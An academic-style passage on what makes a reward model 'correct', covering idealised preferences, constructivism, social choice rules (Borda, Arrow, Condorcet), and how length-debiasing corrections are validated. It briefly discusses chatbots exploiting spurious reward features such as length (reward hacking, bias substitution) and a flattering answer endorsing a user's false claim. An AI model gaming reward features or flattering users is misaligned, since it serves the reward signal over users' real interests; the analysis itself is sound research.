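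These objections are much weaker against our test, in which the rater learned three facts and stayed the same person. But because the test supplies only a few facts, somebody has to choose them. If the rater had also learned that readers of the long explanation remembered less of it a week later, the second verdict might have matched the first. A rater who mistook length for thoroughness will stop preferring the long answer after learning that the extra text is repetition, but one who enjoys examples won't. The test therefore shows whether a particular preference for a long answer depended on a mistake that somebody has thought to correct, not how to classify length in general.

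The test also shows less about flattery than it first appears to, because the rater withdrew approval only of a false statement. If the user had been right about the wall, the same compliments would have come with a correct answer, and the rater would still have liked them after learning the facts. Liking compliments may be as harmless as liking examples. The rater is biased when they treat compliments, or the comfort of agreement, as evidence that the answer is true. A correction that followed the rater's informed verdict would therefore have to leave the reward for justified agreement intact. Removing a single direction failed to do this in the tests by Fein and colleagues.

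### When idealised selves disagree

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) considers the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would favour it. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this view but doubts that it can supply an authoritative standard, because there are many ways to idealise someone and they may lead to different values.

Carlsmith imagines "Galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons no human could follow. He may have discovered something precious, or he may have gone badly astray. If Carlsmith's values are whatever this idealised self values, we have no other standard for checking which. A more ordinary case is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists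 into egoists. An altruist would regard the change as brainwashing before reading the novel and as an insight afterwards.

Our rater might spend a month editing newspaper copy and come to penalize a wasted minute by 0.8, or spend the month teaching beginners and penalize it by 0.3. The editor would prefer B and the teacher A, although both know the same facts about the tides and the two answers. A developer who trusted the editor would subtract 0.9 from A's original lead of 0.6, while one who trusted the teacher would subtract only 0.4.

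Adding information may not help us choose between them. Carlsmith points out that if facts can't tell people what to value in the first place, more facts won't resolve a conflict between their values. The rater may have no current opinion about which kind of training is better, and if they do have one, relying on it would mean treating it as infallible while questioning everything else they think. Asking the idealised rater is no better, because the editor will probably recommend a month of editing and the teacher a month of teaching. A procedure can easily produce people who approve of it. Carlsmith notes that even someone brainwashed into making paperclips might look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment.

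Carlsmith accepts that idealised selves may agree on a great deal, and that the indeterminacy may not matter where they do. Hardly any version of a person would devote their life to eating bricks, and the editor and the teacher would both reject the false answer about the Great Wall. Carlsmith suspects that idealisation appeals to people partly because they confuse it with correcting instrumental mistakes, like drinking petrol in the belief that it is gin. If the rater wanted the user to get a correct answer, the verdict on the wall was a mistake of this kind, and we can see that without appealing to an idealised self.

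Where idealised selves differ, Carlsmith recommends treating them as possible advisers and taking responsibility for choosing between them. A developer who uses the editor's standard has chosen an adviser. That may be a good choice, but the developer hasn't discovered what the rater preferred all along.

### Procedures that make their results correct

A procedural constructivist accepts that there may be no right answer before the procedure begins, but holds that a suitable procedure creates one. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls illustrated this by contrasting a criminal trial with gambling. A defendant's guilt doesn't depend on the trial, so even a fair trial can reach the wrong verdict. With a series of fair bets, there is no independent standard for who should end up with the money, so whatever distribution results is fair because the bets were fair.

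Checking the answer about the wall is like holding a trial. We can judge a procedure for rating such answers by how often it catches falsehoods, and one that misses them is bad even if it treats the raters fairly. Deciding how long an explanation of the tides should be is more like placing the bets, at least when both versions are accurate and clear.

Rawls used this idea to defend principles of justice, arguing that the right ones are those people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Suppose people similarly had to agree on a rule for the length of a chatbot's answers without knowing whether they would be experts or beginners, or how much time they would have to read. They might agree that the chatbot should give the short explanation and offer the examples to anyone who wants them. Answer B would then be correct for a user who gave no sign of wanting more, but only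 because of the rule. People might agree on A instead if the designers of the procedure told them that most users were beginners.

Rawls built some values into the procedure, such as the equal standing of the people who choose. Sharon Street, in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), therefore counts his view as a restricted form of constructivism and defends a more thorough one. For Street, a judgement about what someone has reason to do is correct if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons, so no value has to come from outside that standpoint.

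Our rater thinks that people who ask a factual question should get a true answer. The first verdict conflicts with this judgement once the facts are known, so it was wrong by the rater's own standards. Nothing else the rater values counts against the long explanation, so the second verdict stands. A different rater who hates wasting time could be equally correct in choosing B. On Street's view, a consistent rater who cared nothing for truth would make no mistake in choosing the flattering answer, even knowing the facts. Street accepts this sort of consequence, including for people whose values are consistent but horrifying.

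### Agreed standards for an assistant

Developers might avoid that consequence by asking raters something other than what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. They think learned rewards suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh all their values on one scale, but not a broad assistant, because people's preferences change and depend on context.

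If the people concerned agree that a good assistant doesn't endorse a false claim to please the user, the flattering answer breaks that standard even if the rater never changes the verdict. The same approach applies to the one-sided advice about personal conflicts in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. That advice affects the other person in the conflict, whose interests can shape the standard even if the rater doesn't care about them.

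Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also complain that current training confuses judgements about a particular standard with preferences that take everything into account. Under their proposal, a developer could ask a rater whether an answer endorses a falsehood, and separately whether it contains anything the user has no use for. The two explanations of the tides might both pass. A standard such as "give as much detail as the user needs" rules out an essay on the capital of Peru, but it may well permit an explanation of the tides at either 800 or 2,000 characters. An agreed standard can therefore leave room for taste, although a developer who wants a single score still has to decide how to score the answers that pass.

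In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences are the wrong starting point, because the same ranking can express a deep commitment, a passing fad or an addiction. They point out that economists who try to correct preferences need outside judgements to decide what counts as "full information" or as an ancillary condition. They propose "thick models of value", which record what people value, why they value it and how their values support one another.

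One method has a language model interview people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviewer tries to get past slogans and find out what a person would consider when choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive. Considerations that matter only as a means to something else don't count as values.

In such an interview, our rater might explain that the flattering answer seemed tactful and the other one blunt. Edelman and colleagues consider one value an improvement on another if it corrects an error or omission in it, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. In their example, a person might reconcile honesty and tact through respect for the people they are talking to. A rater who came to think this way would reject the flattering answer because it treats the user as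 someone who can't cope with being wrong.

If asked about the long explanation, the same rater might say that a beginner could follow it. That reason is more informative than a preference for length, because it would count against a later long answer that had no examples. It also suggests that the rater liked something that often comes with length, rather than length itself. But a developer can't work out from a list of values and reasons how many minutes being easy to follow is worth. Edelman and colleagues describe the work on thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

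### Does choosing a procedure bring back the original question?

A realist can reply that all these proposals still require us to justify choosing one procedure over another. The editor's month and the teacher's month lead to different rewards for A and B, and so do different ways of setting up Rawls's agreement. If one procedure is better because it is more likely to find the right answer, there must already have been a right answer to find. If it is better because another procedure selected it, that one needs justifying too, which restarts the regress that Bernheim and Rangel found in choices between choices. If somebody simply picked the procedure, calling its result the "true" reward seems to add no further justification.

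Constructivists can answer that anyone choosing a procedure already values some things and can use those values to judge it, just as people use some of their beliefs to test others. We may reject a verdict because a procedure we trust rules it out, or reject the procedure because it rules out a verdict we are sure of. Rawls described this back-and-forth as a search for reflective equilibrium. The process can stop when nothing the people involved care about gives them a reason to go on. They may later find such a reason, so the result is always open to revision, as it is in science.

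This answer is convincing for the Great Wall. Somebody who asks whether the wall is visible from the Moon normally wants the truth, so a rating procedure that rewarded the wrong answer would defeat the purpose of asking. Few people would trust such a procedure once they noticed this, even if it were fair in other ways. The regress doesn't matter here, because nearly every procedure that anyone would defend gives the same result.

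The same answer helps the constructivist much less with the tides. Wanting to understand them doesn't commit anyone to a view of how much understanding a minute of reading should bring, and people can care about both understanding and time but have nothing further that decides between the editor and the teacher. A constructivist can still say that the reward is correct relative to a procedure, and can criticise a procedure that hides relevant facts or ignores the people it affects. But several procedures may avoid those faults and still give different results about whether A or B should win. A constructivist then has to give up the idea of one true reward for the pair, and admit that the size of the length correction depends on which of these procedures the developer adopts.

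## Whose reward is it when raters disagree?

On the aggregation view, the true reward summarises many people's preferences, so the editor and the teacher can disagree about the tides without either being wrong. A developer who trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons produces such a summary, whether or not they have thought about how to combine them.

Suppose raters see a third correct explanation, C, which is a single sentence, alongside the long A and the shorter B. Sixty percent of the raters like detail and rank the explanations A, B, C. The other 40% find A much too long but want more than a sentence, so they rank them B, C, A. All the raters are consistent, and none has misunderstood anything.

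### The voting rule inside a reward model

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other answers. Adding the shares up gives the same order:

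| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Everyone puts B above C, whereas 40% put A last.

If the model's predicted wins for A added up to less than 1.2, training would raise A's score, because that would make the recorded choices more probable. Training therefore settles when each answer's predicted total equals its actual total. A higher-scoring answer also has a better predicted chance against any opponent, so the order of the scores matches the order of the totals. The fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, though only 40% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, though all of them do.

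The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair is equally likely to be compared, and that the model can give each answer any score. A survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, gives a version in which some answers appear more often than others. The Borda count then becomes an average weighted towards the common answers, so the reward depends on which answers are in the data. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. If the chatbot that supplies the answers writes four nearly identical versions of A, each version totals 2.7 and B totals 2.6, so A wins again even with C included. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide when two answers count as close.

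Cleaning the data can also change which answer wins. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers treat the minority's votes on each pair as noise and replace all the votes with the majority's choice. The fitted reward model then ranks answers by a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests each answer wins. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A gets the highest reward.

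Raters who understood the Borda count could also exploit it. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would drop to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that reward learning gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport.

### Majorities, totals and Arrow's theorem

Borda's rule picks B and majority voting picks A. We might hope to settle the matter by asking which explanation does raters the most good in total, but their rankings don't tell us. Here are two sets of utilities (numbers for how much each group values each answer) that fit the same rankings:

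| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case, 60% of raters | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First case, 40% of raters | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.94** | **0.36** |
| Second case, 60% of raters | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second case, 40% of raters | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | **0.92** | **0.46** | **0.36** |

B is better on average in the first case and A in the second. If raters always choose the answer they value more, both cases produce the same preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the order of average utilities from such data. In the second case, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, but the reward model still ranks B first.

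The Borda count does match the average when raters' departures from the average are drawn independently from the same distribution for every answer. Differences in mood might roughly meet this condition, but a taste for detail doesn't, because it raises the value of every long answer for the raters who have it.

The difference matters most when a few people care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time and harms the poorer students a lot. But the researchers point out that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Adding up utilities also makes sense only if one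 person's 0.9 means the same as another's, and comparisons between two answers can't establish that.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every combination of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking while meeting three conditions. First, if everyone prefers X to Y, the group must too. Second, whether the group puts X above Y must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Third, there must be no dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever everyone else wants. Borda's rule breaks the second condition, because adding C, which nobody prefers to B, moved first place from A to B.

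Majority voting satisfies all three but doesn't always produce a ranking. If a third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, which no scores can reproduce. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that if at least three raters rank answers at random, and every ranking has some chance of occurring, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The theorem doesn't measure how often cycles occur in real preference data, and a cycle among answers that nobody much likes would do little harm.

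In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting produces no cycles if the options lie on a line and each person likes options less as they move away from that person's ideal point in either direction. Raters who differ only in their ideal length fit this description. In the tides example, majority voting therefore gives a consistent ranking with A at the top. Borda's rule also gives a consistent ranking, but with B at the top, so "the group's reward" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses between the two rules.

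### How much can comparisons lose?

Real raters' inconsistency carries some information about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average utility a developer can recover from it. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry formula:

P(user prefers X to Y) = sigmoid(β × (u(X) − u(Y)))

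Users choose more consistently when β is larger. At β = 5, a user picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 about 99% of the time. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2, even with unlimited users. At β = 5 the exact figure is 2.53. Suppose that 9.2% of users value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.04. The minority choose the special answer almost every time, and the majority choose it 45% of the time because they only slightly prefer the others. As a result, every comparison between two answers splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.092, against 0.036 for each of the others, but the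 data can't distinguish it from them.

For standard reward learning, Gölz and colleagues prove only a weaker guarantee, of 6.4 at β = 5. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most of the comparisons involve an answer that the policy almost never writes. The reward model then learns how other answers fare against that one, and may badly misorder the answers the policy does write. Gölz and colleagues describe the reward model as fitting the utility of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices, and a chatbot that pleases this user may serve real users poorly.

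An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It trains a policy to win as many comparisons as possible against whichever rival policy does best against it. Given a Condorcet cycle among three equally strong answers, the policy would write each of them a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues show that this method achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.53 at β = 5. But the guarantee is for the worst case, and the method isn't always better. In the tides example it picks A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others, and in the first case above A is worth much less to raters on average than B.

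### Rewards that contradict every rater

Another way to judge an aggregation rule is to check it against axioms, social choice theory's term for requirements that any reasonable rule should meet. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues tested reward learning against two of them. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers X to Y, X gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores give the same ranking. The reward model in the tides example violates the second axiom, since the majority ranking is A, B, C and the model's is B, A, C.

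Borda's rule never violates Pareto optimality, but it requires that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it computes scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues proved that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the usual training can violate Pareto optimality by giving the higher score to an answer that every rater likes less.

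Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how with an example that needs only one rater. Its two features can be called length and accuracy, and the rater gives accuracy ten times as much weight as length. One answer is much longer than a second and equally accurate. A third is slightly shorter than the second and slightly more accurate, so the rater prefers the third. If the model's weights have a fixed total size, training puts nearly all the weight on length, because the answers in this data differ almost entirely in length. The model then ranks the second answer above the third. When there are many raters, their disagreements limit the weights in much the same way, because large weights make the model confidently mispredict the minority's preferences.

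A reward model can overvalue length simply because the answers in its training data differ more in length than in anything else. This is a mistake on any account of the true reward, since the model's scores conflict with a preference that every rater holds.

More flexible models don't remove the problem entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy show that violations remain possible for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded weights. They restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums in an idealised setting, where the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount, but majority consistency can still fail there. Ge and colleagues constructed a voting rule that satisfies both axioms, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than Bradley–Terry fitting. Pareto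 violations matter more when the "voters" are a few written principles, because large groups of raters are seldom unanimous. A model might then score an answer higher even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

### Whose opinions do reward models match?

Since the result depends on who votes, we can ask whose opinions existing reward models resemble. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven open reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every answer choice, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

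How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and matched groups with more extreme political views less closely. Asking the models to take a particular group's point of view did not correct the imbalance.

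Nobody chose these groups as the people whose preferences should count, so the finding is awkward for developers who see a reward model as representing humanity's preferences. It is weaker evidence that the models favor Southern opinions, because a model whose percentages are fairly even across the replies will best match whichever groups are most divided among themselves, and people with extreme views tend to agree with one another. Scores for one-line survey replies may also be a poor guide to how a model compares two long explanations of the tides.

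### When a length effect is somebody's taste

People seem to differ in how much they want to read. Raters as a whole favour long answers, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that individuals often disagree about the right amount of detail. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 24% of participants asked a chatbot at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% asked for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. This would be surprising if people favoured length only because of inattention that affected everyone equally.

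To see what a length correction does to such tastes, go back to the original comparison, in which A led B by 0.6 and the correction subtracted 0.9. The same figures could come from two groups of raters:

| Raters | A's lead from content | A's lead from length | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like detail (60%) | −0.6 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Indifferent to length (40%) | +0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |
| **Average** | **−0.3** | **+0.9** | **+0.6** |

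The last row is a plain average of the groups' scores, which is simpler than the Borda count. Subtracting the average length effect leaves −0.3, so B wins, even though both groups prefer A. The detail lovers prefer A because it is longer, and the others prefer it for its content. The correction therefore violates Pareto optimality. Keeping only the factors that every rater responds to, as Ng and colleagues propose, would have the same effect here, because 40% of raters don't respond to length.

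If the two groups had agreed about the content, both giving B an advantage of 0.3, the corrected score would have matched the view of the 40% exactly. A developer who removes the length effect in that case sides with the minority, perhaps without knowing that the raters disagreed.

A defender of the correction can argue that the 60% mistook length for thoroughness. Most aggregationists would gladly count informed preferences instead of mistaken ones, but we can't conclude from the 0.9 that these raters made a mistake.

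Under the aggregation view, a reward model can still have errors, including errors from sampling. Suppose detail lovers are 60% of the raters but only 30% of the people who will use the chatbot. The average length effect for the users is 0.45, so the reward model gives length twice the weight it should. Subtracting 0.45 from A's lead would leave 0.15, which is still wrong because the two groups also differ about content. The developer should instead reweight the raters to match the users, which gives A a lead of 0.375. Near-duplicate answers and comparisons that differ in little except length are also sampling errors.

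A developer can also apply the wrong rule. In the three-answer example, ranking B above A is an error if the developer has told its users that the majority decides, but correct if it has promised them the explanation with the best Borda count.

We can identify both kinds of error without knowing which explanation of the tides is best. But on this view, a developer can't say that well-informed raters who were properly sampled and correctly counted all put too much weight on length, because there is no correct weight to compare theirs with. The view also doesn't determine whose preferences should count. InstructGPT's reward model summarised the preferences of about 40 contractors, but a developer could instead count those of users, the general public, or people who never see the answers but are affected by them.

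### A reward for each group

If disagreement causes the trouble, developers could stop combining everyone's preferences into one score. In the tides example, a chatbot could give A to the 60% who prefer it and B to the other 40%, so everyone would get their first choice without a voting rule. Developers wouldn't need a length correction either, because they would treat liking detail as a fact about the user rather than an error in the model.

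Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to model differences between raters. Some researchers group raters into clusters and train a reward model for each cluster. Others learn a few components of reward that all raters share, then use a few of each person's choices to estimate how much each component matters to that person. The data must record who made which choice, and one choice per person isn't enough. If everyone chooses once between the same two options and the votes split evenly, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one option and half the other. Two comparisons from each person can be enough to distinguish these cases, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary.

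Separate rewards work well for length, because one reader's long answer doesn't affect other readers, but they work badly for flattery. A user who likes to hear that they were right in a quarrel would get a reward model that favors telling them so, and the other person in the quarrel has no say in it. Halpern and colleagues mention the related worry that personal rewards narrow what people read and confirm what they already think. Raters within a cluster also disagree, so a developer who trains one reward per cluster still needs a rule for handling those disagreements. Training one reward per person avoids that problem, but each rater's own judgments are inconsistent.

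A developer can also use a single reward model that represents disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to output a distribution of possible scores for each answer. Their training data mixed comparisons by helpfulness with comparisons by harmlessness, without recording which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One of their models did so 32% of the time when they compared average scores, but only 13% when they compared the lowest percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness stayed at 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

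Using the lowest percentile is also a voting rule, and it gives the people who like an answer least something close to a veto. That seems right when the answer explains how to commit a crime. In the tides example, it would probably reject A because 40% of raters put it last, however much the others wanted the detail. These models also treat the scores of two answers as varying independently. That is doubtful for length, since a rater who likes one long answer will probably like the next.

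### When a vote can find the truth

An older argument for pooling everyone's judgements fits better with the idea of a single true reward. In 1785 Condorcet proved the jury theorem. Suppose that a question has a right answer and each voter independently has a 60% chance of finding it. A majority of 11 voters is then right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Under these assumptions, disagreement between voters is noise that averages out with enough votes.

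Asking many raters whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon makes sense if most of them are more likely than not to answer correctly. But if a confident tone misleads them so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 raters is right about 2% of the time, and adding raters lowers that chance further. Raters who share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, also make correlated errors, so a group of them is less informative than its size suggests.

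The jury theorem assumes there is a right answer for the votes to converge on. Ge and colleagues say that fitting one reward by maximum likelihood, as Bradley–Terry training does, suits raters who are making noisy estimates of the same truth, but not raters whose values or priorities differ. A 60–40 split between two answers looks the same in either case. Following the same raters over many pairs would help distinguish them, because raters who like detail would keep choosing the longer answer, while random errors would go both ways. But a consistent preference for longer answers could also be a consistent mistake, and the jury theorem gives no way to tell.

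Even if one of the three explanations were truly best, identifying it from the votes would require an assumption about how raters make mistakes. Condorcet assumed that a voter is equally likely to judge any pair correctly, however far apart the options are in quality. On that assumption, the ranking that best fits the votes in the tides example is A, B, C. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, mistakes are more common between answers of similar quality, and the ranking that fits best is B, A, C.

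## What would make a debiased reward more correct than the original?

After correcting a reward model for length, a developer has two sets of scores to choose from. In the running example, the long answer A scores 0.6 higher than the shorter answer B before the correction and 0.3 lower after it. Researchers use five kinds of test to show that a correction is an improvement, and each relies on an assumption.

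- **Accuracy on a labelled benchmark:** the corrected model picks the better of two answers more often. This assumes that the labels are right and that length doesn't give them away.
- **Agreement with other raters:** the corrected scores are closer to the judgements of people who didn't supply the training data. Those people must not share the bias.
- **Resistance to gaming:** a chatbot can no longer gain much from a trick such as wordiness. The trick must add nothing of value.
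- **Invariance to a feature:** the scores no longer vary with length. This is an improvement only if length shouldn't matter.
- **Results of training:** a chatbot trained on the corrected reward turns out better. Someone has to be able to tell which chatbot is better.

A test is circular if a correction passes it only because both rest on the same assumption.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

In 2024, Dubois and colleagues tested their length correction for AlpacaEval by comparing the leaderboard's rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. Across 38 chatbots, the correction raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

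This test isn't circular, because nobody had corrected the Arena votes for length. Removing the effect of length from AlpacaEval's ranking made it more like the Arena ranking. It should have made the two less alike if the voters had liked long answers as much as AlpacaEval's AI judge did, so the judge seems to have overrated length compared with the voters.

But the voters may have been wrong. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because its users may go by surface features and miss factual errors. AlpacaEval originally had no length correction because people showed a similar preference for longer answers. The correction came after chatbot developers found ways to exploit the judge that probably would not have worked on people.

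Dubois and colleagues also asked several chatbots for concise, normal and detailed answers. After the correction, the spread of a chatbot's win rates across the three instructions fell from 25% to 10% of their average. The baseline chatbot's detailed answers beat its normal ones 64.3% of the time before the correction and 51.6% after it.

This result is closer to circular. The corrected win rate is meant to ignore length, so it should vary less when the answers' lengths change. The regression could have estimated the effect of length badly, so the result does show that the correction works as intended, but it doesn't show that the correction is desirable. Even a leaderboard that gave every chatbot 50% would be insensitive to wordiness. A good leaderboard should mark down a concise answer if it leaves out something useful.

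The researchers tried two other corrections. Dividing the win rate by a function of the difference in length gave a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena. Averaging separately over the chatbot's longer and shorter answers gave 0.95, but that method was easy to game by cutting bad answers short. All three methods did at least slightly better than no correction. But with only 38 chatbots, such small differences are very weak evidence of how much of the length effect a developer should remove.

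### A benchmark that favours short answers

Huang and colleagues tested their method, which subtracts the average reward at each length, on RewardBench. Across 33 reward models, the average benchmark score rose by 2.93 points, or by 3.11 when they combined the method with a fixed penalty per character. A few models got worse, but only by about a point.

The benchmark's labels don't depend on the correction, so this test isn't circular either. But the shorter answer is the right one in 60% of the pairs, and in 90% of those in the hard chat category. A reward model could therefore score higher by favoring shorter answers, without judging quality any better.

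Imagine a reward model that can't judge quality and picks the longer answer 70% of the time, when the longer answer is better in 40% of pairs. It is right 46% of the time (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6). Without its preference for length, it would be right 50% of the time. If it always picked the shorter answer, it would be right 60% of the time, a gain of 14 points from replacing one length bias with the opposite one.

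Huang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Reward models with a stronger preference for length gained more in the hard chat category, with a correlation of 0.76. The average gain across RewardBench was largest when the researchers multiplied the correction by 1.4, which is more than is needed to remove the link between length and score. By RewardBench's standard, a reward model with no length bias is therefore less correct than one with a mild bias towards short answers. Huang and colleagues accept that the ideal correlation for RewardBench is slightly negative, but this is a result of how its pairs were put together, and another set of pairs could favour long answers.

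### Testing a length correction with length-corrected scores

Huang and colleagues also had eight reward models rank 184 chatbots. The correction moved the rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval. After correction, one reward model reached a correlation of 0.951 with the August 2024 Arena ranking. The corrected rankings usually matched the Arena ranking better when the effect of length had been removed from it, which the researchers treat as further validation.

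That last comparison is circular. If we remove the effect of length from two rankings, they will tend to agree more, even if the Arena's voters had good reasons for preferring long answers. The closer match with the ordinary Arena ranking is better evidence.

The same problem affects their training experiments. They trained two chatbots with each of two reward models, and the correction raised the length-controlled win rate by about 7 to 10 points while shortening the answers by 15% to 24%. A length-controlled judge is designed not to penalize an answer for being short, so these win rates don't measure whether readers missed what the shorter answers left out.

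They also ran a less circular check, using eight standard benchmarks in subjects such as maths and general knowledge. Training on the original rewards lowered the chatbots' average scores, in one case from 63.7 to 55.3. Training on the corrected rewards did less damage, and so did training with a simple penalty on length. These benchmarks are marked without any adjustment for length, so the results are evidence that the original reward did harm. They are weaker evidence that the correction recovered the true reward, because the corrected rewards may have just changed the chatbots less.

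### One benchmark score, four outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove a limit on what any test on a fixed set of answers can show. They study what they call reward bias substitution, in which a developer removes one bias and training then exploits another. For example, a length penalty discourages a chatbot from hedging, because hedges add words, so its answers may become more confident as well as shorter.

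To classify a correction, they compare two chatbots trained from the same starting point, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. There are four main outcomes:

- **Success:** the true reward of the chatbot's answers rises, and no other spurious feature changes.
- **Contaminated success:** the true reward rises, but another spurious feature changes too.
- **Substitution:** the true reward doesn't rise, and another spurious feature changes.
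- **Overcorrection:** the true reward falls, and no other spurious feature changes.

The proof uses an invented case in which we know the true reward. Each answer has three features (length, confidence and accuracy), all measured on the same scale. The true reward is accuracy alone. The original reward model adds up all three features, and the corrected one adds only confidence and accuracy. The three features are unrelated in the benchmark's answers. The original model picks the more accurate of two answers about 70% of the time, and the corrected model 75% of the time.

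The developer now uses each reward to train a chatbot. If that chatbot's longer answers tend to be more accurate, rewarding length will also raise accuracy. With a standard penalty for drifting from the starting policy, including accuracy in the reward raises average accuracy by 1. Adding length or confidence to the reward changes the average further by that feature's correlation with accuracy in the chatbot's own answers. The table shows four chatbots that differ only in these correlations.

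| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Confidence, original → corrected reward | Accuracy, original → corrected reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

The corrected model scores 75% on the benchmark in every row, because the benchmark's answers, the two reward models and the true reward don't change between rows. Only the chatbot changes, and the benchmark contains no information about it. Adding more answers of the same kind, measuring more of their features or revealing the true reward of each one wouldn't provide that information.

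(In the published proof, length and confidence are positively correlated in the middle two cases, so the correction lowers confidence. The argument works either way. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in another spurious feature, even a welcome one.)

The example also shows that "more correct" could mean a better estimate of accuracy or a better reward to train on. The corrected reward estimates accuracy better in all four rows, since it contains one error instead of two. But in the last two rows it trains a less accurate chatbot, because the undeserved bonus for length happened to encourage accuracy. A realist could consistently say that the corrected scores are closer to the truth and that the developer should train on the original ones.

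Lamparth and colleagues point out that benchmark accuracy also misses the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change how the answers rank, so accuracy stays the same. But it has the same effect on training as halving the penalty for drift. Corrections usually change how spread out the scores are, so a chatbot trained on corrected scores may behave differently for that reason alone.

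The theorem shows that a benchmark that doesn't account for the chatbot can't predict the outcome for every chatbot, but it may still predict the outcome fairly well for most. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of error. Their accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of using the models to select answers, and 0.61 with the results of reinforcement learning, as judged by other reward models.

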